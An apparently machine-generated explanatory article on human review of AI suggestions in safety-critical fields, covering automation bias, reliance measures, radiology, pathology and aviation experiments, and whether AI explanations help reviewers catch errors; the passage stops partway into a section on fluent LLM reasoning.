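# Human review of AI suggestions in safety-critical work: automation bias, comparison views and the review of disagreements

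## What does it mean to review an AI's suggestion?

In human review of AI suggestions, a computer system proposes a judgement and a person decides whether to act on it. This happens in medicine, aviation, the military and safety engineering. For instance, a radiologist opens a chest X-ray on which software has already drawn a box around a patch of lung. The software looks for nodules, small growths that may be early cancer. The patch could be a nodule, a place where two ribs overlap, or the shadow of a nipple. The radiologist has to decide which, and the hospital hopes that the radiologist and the software together will do better than either would alone.

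Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (CAD stands for computer-aided detection), had three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a nodule or mass. The radiologists believed that an AI had drawn the boxes on the images, but the researchers had placed them and included deliberate errors. Twelve images without any growth had a box around something harmless. One radiologist accepted 8 of these 12 false boxes, and the other two accepted 1 each. Another 12 images had a growth but no box. The radiologist who had accepted the most false boxes got 2 of these right, compared with 8 when reading the same images without boxes at least two weeks later. Three readers are too few to generalise from, but the pilot illustrates why review is difficult. The reviewer has to notice both wrong and missing marks when most of the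 marks are right.

### Decision support and full automation

A decision support system proposes a judgement or action, which a person may accept, change or reject. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without anyone deciding on the individual case.

The boxes on the X-rays are a common kind of decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers devices that "identify, mark, highlight" parts of an image or otherwise direct a clinician's attention to them. Some displays add a number. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested mammography software that gave every examination a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marked the location of any finding that scored 10 or more with a coloured patch.

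The line between decision support and automation is less clear than the two definitions suggest. The American Medical Association (AMA) classifies medical AI for billing codes in *CPT Appendix S*, which it revised in May 2026. Assistive software brings out relevant data without drawing a conclusion, augmentative software computes something new, such as a risk score, and autonomous software produces an interpretation by itself. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must still implement or reject each recommendation, which makes the software decision support by the definition above. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless the physician stops it in time. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient and continues until someone intervenes. The distinction therefore depends on what happens if the physician does nothing. Decision support takes no action without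 the physician, whereas at Level II failing to respond has the same effect as approving.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed more than 460,000 women at 12 German breast screening sites where radiologists could choose to use an AI. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and radiologists read those too. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations. Among the 260,739 women whose screening involved the AI, 20 cancers that radiologists found despite a "normal" tag would have been missed. The estimated detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in screening without AI. Automating these readings may well be defensible, but no radiologist would then be able to catch a cancer that the AI had wrongly tagged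 as normal.

### Who answers first

When a person does review an AI's suggestion, the order in which they see the suggestion and the evidence can vary. In the X-ray pilot, the AI's box was on the screen from the start, so the reviewer saw it before the evidence or at the same time. Radiologists call this concurrent reading.

The person can also answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, and then looked again with the AI's output in view. They changed their grade in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. The German screening software used the same order in its "safety net". The radiologist first read the examination unaided. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the software had rated the examination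 highly suspicious, an alert marked the region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Such an alert can help catch a cancer the radiologist missed, but it can't correct a false alarm, because it appears only when the radiologist has found nothing suspicious.

In another arrangement, the person and the AI judge the case separately, and neither sees the other's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme like this, which it calls the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. Breast screening has long worked in a similar way, with two human readers and a further reading, called arbitration, to settle whether to recall the woman. Strictly speaking, nobody in the confirmation tree reviews the AI's suggestion, since even the tie-breaker judges the case afresh.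 That takes a second expert's time, and in the ten datasets analysed, the tie-breaker had to step in for between 22% and 49% of cases.

The order matters because the first answer a person sees can bias their later judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to consider timing, along with details such as the size and shape of the mark, when they test whether a device helps clinicians.

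### Errors on both sides

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, without checking enough other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

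Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as when a doctor using electronic prescribing software withdraws a safe prescription because of a false warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when the doctor enters a dangerous dose and assumes it is safe because no warning appears. Participants in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of error.

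Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. People often use "overreliance" and "automation bias" interchangeably, but overreliance is a result and automation bias is a way of arriving at it. A doctor can check everything and still accept a plausible wrong answer. Someone who clicks "accept" on every suggestion from a very good system will mostly be right, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, would not call that appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. Leaning towards the AI is not in itself a bias. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that the best policy for a person with an imperfect alarm is to require less evidence of their own when the alarm sounds and more when it is silent.

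How likely a flag is to be right depends on how accurate the system is and how common true cases are. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader or system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everything examined. In the X-ray pilot, two thirds of the images showed a growth, the simulated AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and 96 of its 120 boxes were correct. In the German screening programme, about 6 women in 1,000 had breast cancer. Among 1,000 such women, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 5 of the 6 cancers and 199 of the 994 healthy women, so roughly one flag in forty would be right. Screening software needs a much higher specificity to be usable, and the system in the Swedish mammography study left 96% of healthy women unflagged.

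Prevalence seems to change the human reader as well. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers at a specificity of 98%. The study's readers, working without AI, caught 81% at a specificity of 67%. The researchers think the readers gradually sensed how many cancers there were and became quicker to raise suspicion. But prevalence may not be the whole explanation, because the original radiologists were different people and had known about symptoms and earlier biopsies. Even so, results from any experiment with a disproportionate share of disease cases in its test set should be interpreted with care.

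### A thousand cases

Suppose a reviewer and an AI separately judge 1,000 cases with two possible answers, such as whether an engine part is "cracked" or "sound". The reviewer is right on 800 and the AI on 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent, although real errors overlap more because some cases are hard for everybody. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720 cases. Only the AI is right on 180, only the reviewer on 80, and neither on 20.

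Each case has only two possible answers, so the reviewer and the AI agree whenever both are wrong. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 260 cases. If the reviewer never abandons an answer that the AI shares, seeing the AI's answer can change the result only in those 260 cases. A trusting reviewer accepts the AI's answer in 90% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. For a sceptical reviewer, the figures are 70% and 30% respectively.

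| Who is right at the start | Cases | Trusting reviewer ends up right | Sceptical reviewer ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Only the AI | 180 | 162 | 126 |
| Only the human | 80 | 32 | 56 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 914 | 902 |

The AI is right in 180 of the 260 conflicts. The sceptical reviewer resists 56 of the AI's errors and the trusting reviewer resists 32, so the sceptic gets 24 more cases right when the AI is wrong. But the sceptic also gets 36 more cases wrong when the AI is right, and so ends up with 12 fewer correct cases overall.

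Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, separates two things that the totals combine. One is discrimination, here the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The other is the threshold, or how much it takes for the reviewer to accept advice. Berger and colleagues measure discrimination as *d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The trusting reviewer scores 1.03 and the sceptic 1.05, so their discrimination is nearly the same, but the trusting reviewer has a lower threshold. The lower threshold works better with an AI that is usually right when the two disagree, but it would not with a weaker AI.

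Researchers measure reliance in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reviewer. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is 95% for the trusting reviewer and 89% for the sceptic. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria for excessive reliance, one of which is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. Since the AI here is right 90% of the time, the trusting reviewer relies on it too much by this criterion and the sceptic does not, even though the trusting reviewer is more accurate. Another criterion is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones, which neither reviewer does.

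In 20 cases, the reviewer and the AI were both wrong from the start. The traditional count, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, treats these as overreliance because the reviewer ended up with the AI's wrong answer, even though the AI changed nothing. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases where human and AI differ, which seems right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two measures on that basis. Relative AI reliance is the share of the reviewer's own errors that they correct by switching to right advice (90% for the trusting reviewer, 70% for the sceptic). Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that they keep against wrong advice (40% and 70%). Both measures require a record of the reviewer's answer before they saw the AI's. The concurrent arrangement produces no such record,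 so an observer usually cannot tell whether the reviewer accepted the suggestion or reached the same answer independently.

Real reviewers can be far more stubborn than either of these two. Berger and colleagues estimate that people accepted correct opposing advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%, across ten datasets that range from skin cancer to faked videos and include many lay participants. At those rates, the reviewer of the 1,000 cases would get about 845 right, which is better than working alone but well short of the 900 that the AI gets right without any help. If an independent second person who is also right 80% of the time decided the conflicts instead, the total would be 928, but this would require 260 extra judgements.

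### When one error costs more than another

All these totals count every error equally, but in safety-critical work errors are seldom equally serious. In breast screening, a missed cancer may mean later and less effective treatment, while a false alarm causes anxiety and perhaps a needless biopsy. Two reviewers with the same accuracy may make very different numbers of each error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who got an AI's recommendation and people who got no help, but those with a recommendation needed less evidence to answer "yes", so their errors shifted towards false alarms.

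Suppose again that the 1,000 cases are engine parts, and that in every conflict the AI passes the part as sound while the reviewer suspects a crack. The AI's 80 errors are then missed cracks, and the reviewer's 180 are false alarms. The trusting reviewer lets 48 cracked parts through and scraps 18 good ones. The sceptical reviewer lets 24 through and scraps 54. If a missed crack is more than one and a half times as bad as a scrapped part, the sceptic is the better inspector despite the lower score, and for an aircraft engine the ratio is presumably much higher. If the AI's errors had all been false alarms instead, the trusting reviewer would have missed fewer cracks, and the same weighting would favour that reviewer.

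The general rule is to raise the alarm whenever the chance of a true case, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the chance of a non-case multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the alarm should be raised whenever the chance of a true case is above 1 in 21. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the same reasoning to the decision to engage a target with a weapon. A false positive there means firing at something that is not a target, and accepting the alert may be the more harmful mistake.

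Errors of the same kind can differ in seriousness. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had missed people near railway tracks, and they rated it lower when the missed person was in danger. Guo and colleagues account for such differences by measuring a reviewer's losses in payoffs, so that a wrongly accepted suggestion is weighted by how serious its consequences are. Someone has to set those payoffs first, and an experiment on reviewers cannot determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed crack.

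## How often do trained professionals accept wrong AI advice, and why?

The trusting and sceptical reviewers are hypothetical, as are the rates at which they follow wrong advice. Psychologists began to measure real rates in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in airline cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated monitor with people who had to watch the instruments themselves.

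### Students in a flight simulator

The 80 participants in the study described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, were undergraduates, not pilots. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target circle centred on the symbol for their own aircraft, a task that took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

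Half of the students had an automated aid that reported events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events, so a student who relied on it would make an omission error. For another 6, it displayed a prompt that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it would make a commission error.

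Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid nevertheless improved their performance overall. On the 88 events where it worked properly, students with the aid averaged 83 correct responses and students without it averaged 72. On the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid averaged about 6 fewer correct responses than the others. Across all 100 events, they averaged 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events where the aid failed, not of all 100. At the same rates of gain and loss, the aid would have stopped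 improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five.

Professional pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a message reporting an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before take-off of five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

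### Why people stop looking

Skitka suggested several explanations to Aviation Today. People take mental shortcuts, they make less effort when they share a task, and they tend to defer to a computer as they would to an authority. The simulator data give some support to the second explanation, since students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, instead explain these errors mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks can't watch everything, so they look where looking is most likely to be useful. If an aid is right 19 times out of 20, a pilot who checks it against the gauges will nearly always find that it was right. With each uneventful flight, the pilot learns to see the check as unnecessary and checks less. Because the aid seldom fails,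 nothing corrects the habit. A heavy workload makes this worse, since every check takes time from other tasks.

On this account, omission and commission errors have a common source. In an omission error, the person doesn't look at the gauge because nothing prompted them to. In a commission error, they either don't look at the gauge that contradicts the prompt, or look at it but don't take in what it means. If people can look at the evidence and still miss it, a display that only shows the evidence may not prevent these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found both kinds of error in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

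The simulator results only partly fit this account. The researchers found no significant difference in how well students with and without the aid kept the target centred, though those with the aid should have done better if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. Students with the aid didn't find the task easier either. They had learned to depend on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

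Skitka's group also tried several remedies, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" next to every prompt made a difference to either kind of error. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them in advance followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation did not reduce omissions. Attention may explain this difference, because seeing a prompt can remind a student to be suspicious of it, whereas nothing reminds the student to look for an event that the aid has missed.

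Anchoring is a separate mechanism. A doctor who reads the suggestion "pneumonia" before looking at an X-ray may examine the image carefully but still adjust too little from that starting point. Looking for longer would not necessarily help, because the suggestion has already affected how the doctor interprets the image.

### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

Unlike the cockpit aids, which displayed short prompts, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs would catch such errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how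 to evaluate their output.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without errors. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reproduces, the errors were meant to be ones a trained doctor could identify.

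Three reviewers then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

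These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians in the flawed-advice group would have put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

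These physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had it. Warning cues may help more than training. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they raised the scores of physicians with AI training by 7.6 percentage points.

### Automation bias or just wrong information?

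Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial's result may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who relies on a mistaken textbook or colleague will also do worse than one who gets correct information. To call the result automation bias, researchers would have to show that the physicians checked the advice too little or gave it extra weight because it came from a machine, and the trial measured neither.

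Two more control groups would settle much of the dispute. The first would diagnose the same cases without AI advice. If this group had scored 73%, the flawed set of recommendations would have done no net harm, and the gap between the trial's two groups would show how much the good recommendations helped. If it had scored 85%, the good recommendations would have been useless and the planted errors would explain the whole gap. The trial's results are consistent with either case and anything in between.

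The second control group would receive the same wrong advice under the name of a human colleague. If their scores fell just as far, the physicians would be too ready to accept advice in general, and blaming automation would be misleading.

Some experiments include a group or condition without advice. In the simulator study, participants missed 3% of events without the aid and 41% of the same events with it, which leaves little doubt that relying on the aid did harm. In medicine, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from an AI that they had deliberately biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7%, below their baseline, so wrong advice can make doctors less accurate than they were without it.

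In an experiment on chest X-rays, physicians each diagnosed eight cases with the help of written advice, some of it inaccurate. Some physicians believed the advice came from an AI, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy in both groups.

On this evidence, Zwaan and colleagues are probably right about commission errors in diagnosis, at least in that a person can mislead physicians just as easily as AI can. This affects the choice of remedy, because a course about the peculiarities of AI would miss much of the problem if doctors yield as easily to each other. Their objection explains omission errors less well, because when the simulator's aid gave no alert, students had no false statement to believe and the gauges were in plain view.

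Physicians don't always accept wrong AI advice, either. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which an LLM explained its diagnoses. When the LLM was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Resistance increased with clinical experience. The results may differ from the Pakistani trial's because of how difficult the cases were, since a doctor who already knows the answer can reject a wrong one even when it is explained well.

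### Pathologists who met the AI halfway

Diagnoses are usually right or wrong, so they show an adviser's influence only when someone changes their mind. Numerical estimates can also reveal smaller shifts. For example, pathologists often estimate by eye the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because some genetic tests are unreliable when there are too few.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. It was very accurate on about half of the images and had substantial error rates on the rest.

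The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that one method of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates, the expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one.

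The 7% figure understates how often these pathologists give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong, because the 560 also include all the cases where the AI was right and all those where the expert had been wrong from the start. Similarly, the trusting reviewer of the 1,000 cases gives up 48 correct answers, which is 4.8% of the total but 60% of the 80 cases in which the AI was wrong and the reviewer had been right.

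The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, however. People who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, so some estimates would probably have crossed the threshold without an AI. The experiment had no second unaided round, so the number of such changes is unknown.

The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much each number contributed to the final estimate. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44, so the experts moved almost halfway towards the AI's prediction. For example, if an expert correctly estimates that a sample contains 20% tumour cells and the AI predicts 40%, moving halfway gives a final estimate of 30%. That is on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the expert never accepted the AI's answer.

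Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and about equally accurate estimates is usually a better guess than either. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts moved less far towards the AI when its predictions were poor, so they could tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent. But they still moved towards the poor ones, which suggests a bias.

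The experts went from right to wrong equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 estimates each. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This difference could be due to chance, because the cases were few and varied widely. The evidence on reliance is firmer because it draws on nearly all the estimates. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its number, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

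### Sixty patients with a meaningless label

In all these experiments, people had to spot an error in a single case. A doctor who uses the same system for months has another chance to catch its errors, because they can see how their patients do. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from such feedback. Its two experiments recruited physicians through an online survey platform and had 105 and 118 participants after exclusions.

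Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as low in sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

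The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, which was the difference between the two recovery rates. The average ratings were 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group.

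One explanation is that the label affected what evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment, a typical physician left only about 3 of the 30 "high" patients untreated, which is too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. But this can't fully explain the ratings. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 11 of the "low" patients and left about 19 untreated, which allowed a fair comparison, yet still rated a useless drug at nearly 50. The physicians may have counted recoveries after treatment and neglected recoveries without it. They would have seen about 16 recoveries among the treated "high" patients and about 8 among the treated "low" patients, which would also explain why the drug seemed better for the "high" group.

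The AI therefore caused only part of the error. People often believe that an ineffective treatment works when most patients recover anyway, even without an AI. The label added about 20 points, the difference between the two groups. Even that difference may have little to do with the label coming from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in laypeople, in a version of the task that did not stress that an AI had classified the patients. Neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

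The task was also very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. In practice, doctors have medical histories and test results to go on, but they also wait weeks or months to learn how a patient has done, and sometimes never find out. If physicians can't detect that a label is meaningless when the outcome appears seconds after each decision, it would be unwise to count on experience alone to expose a faulty system in a hospital.

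### Why the rates can't be compared

These results measure different things, so the gap between 7% for pathologists and 65% for students is not evidence that pathologists are far more careful.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the AI was wrong | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students, half with the aid | 12 of 100 events | Share of wrong prompts followed | 65% |
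| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Average score over all six cases | 73.3%, against 84.9% with error-free advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Correct estimates overturned, out of all assisted estimates | 7% |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | The label was never informative | Difference in perceived effectiveness between the two labels | 18.5 and 20.4 points out of 100 |

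Only the first result is a rate of accepting wrong advice. The pathology figure divides by a much larger number of cases, and the other two are not acceptance rates. The pathologists' 7% can be compared with rates from older medical experiments that counted the same way. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review of these experiments found rates between 6% and 11%.

The errors also differed in how easy they were to catch, which affects how to interpret the error rates. In the simulator, participants only had to glance at a gauge that was always right. The physicians in Pakistan had to work out a different diagnosis, and the pathologists would have had to count cells, which takes too long for routine work.

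The AI in most of these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital or an airline would tolerate, so the results could look better or worse than reality. Frequent errors make people more careful, and if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that people pay less attention to a more reliable system, they would catch a smaller share of a better system's errors. But a better system also makes fewer errors for them to miss. Multiplying an experiment's acceptance rate by a system's error rate therefore would not reliably predict how many patients the system will harm.

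### Rejecting advice that is right

The pathologists crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues thought they were reluctant to accept contrary suggestions, whether right or wrong. Such underreliance gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because a doctor who overrules a correct AI appears to be exercising judgement. But underreliance can do more damage than automation bias when the AI is more accurate than the doctor.

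Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed over 100 experiments in many fields. They compared people working with an AI to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever performed better. The combination performed worse on average, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining the two brought gains when people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed people.

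AI has improved a great deal since those experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a newer meta-analysis in which AI agents search for new experiments, extract the results and add them to the total. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, with a *g* of −0.35 and a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the shortfall has not necessarily grown. The earlier pattern would lead one to expect growth, however, because AI now outperforms humans on more tasks.

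The comparison is demanding because a team can do better than its human member and still count as a failure if the AI alone would have done better. A hospital may not know in advance which of the two is better at a given task. Still, the same shortfall appears among doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians could use an LLM and others had only conventional resources. The physicians with the LLM did significantly worse than the LLM alone.

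Some doctors now argue that human review will soon harm patients. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. They partly blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They say that about 75% of studies on the subject find this aversion and that it is strongest in highly trained experts.

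Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in AI companies, which is a reason to read it critically but not to dismiss it. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. The evidence also gives little detail about which mistakes the physicians corrected and which they introduced. This matters because a physician who lowers average accuracy could still make care safer by catching the most dangerous errors.

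In the 1,000 cases, underreliance can cause more errors than overreliance. A reviewer who followed advice at the rates that Berger and colleagues estimated would correctly reject the AI's advice in 64 of the 80 cases in which only the human was right at first, but would also wrongly reject it in 119 of the 180 cases in which only the AI was right. For review to improve on the AI's answers, a reviewer who rejected wrong advice just as often would have to accept correct advice in more than 64% of the cases in which only the AI was right, nearly twice the estimated 34%.

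## Does showing the AI's reasoning or confidence help people catch its errors?

A reviewer has to get better at telling right advice from wrong to catch more of an AI's errors without also rejecting more of its correct answers. Designers often try to help by showing more than the answer, such as the AI's reasons or confidence.

### What a display can show

Suppose software suggests that a patient's chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A heat map would colour the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. A list of possible diagnoses would put pneumonia first, perhaps followed by heart failure and a collapsed section of lung. Step-by-step reasoning would lead from the patient's fever and a cloudy patch in the right lung to a diagnosis of pneumonia. A confidence figure might be 85%. The software could also point the doctor to evidence to check, such as last month's X-ray, which doesn't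 show the patch.

A confidence figure can help a doctor decide how carefully to check an image, but only a heat map suggests where to look. Even then, a bright area over the right lung fits pneumonia, collapsed tissue and fluid equally well. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that small changes to an image can substantially change its heat map, and that Grad-CAM, a popular technique for making heat maps, may highlight a broad region instead of the relevant structure. Designers still use such displays widely. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counts image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer.

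Some claims in the AI's step-by-step reasoning are easy to check against the image. For example, the doctor can see whether there is a cloudy patch. It is harder to check whether the patch means pneumonia, because that takes the same expertise as making the diagnosis.

### Checking has to be easier than starting afresh

An explanation is most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, for example, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Many medical judgements are not this easy to check. Even with a heat map of the tumour, the pathologists would still have had to count cells to verify the AI's estimate.

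If checking an AI's explanation takes as long as doing the task afresh, the explanation saves a busy reviewer no time, and it prevents no errors if the reviewer accepts the answer unchecked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

Explanations also take time to read. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, timed 85 doctors and medical students as they judged whether a finding suggested by an AI was present on chest X-rays. They took an average of 36.0 seconds per image with the suggestion alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a written explanation and 43.1 with both. Across all the images, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

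An explanation can help even a reviewer who doesn't confirm every step, because one plainly false step can expose a wrong answer in seconds. The argument about the effort of checking is therefore a little too strict. Explanations only help in this way if wrong answers come with visibly bad explanations and people notice them.

In a 2023 experiment completed by 457 US clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice the errors of deliberately biased AI models. One model diagnosed pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps that highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues did not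 test whether explanations in words would help more.

### Fluent reasons for a wrong answer

Reasons in words bring a problem of their own, because readers may find a fluent case convincing whether or not the diagnosis is right.

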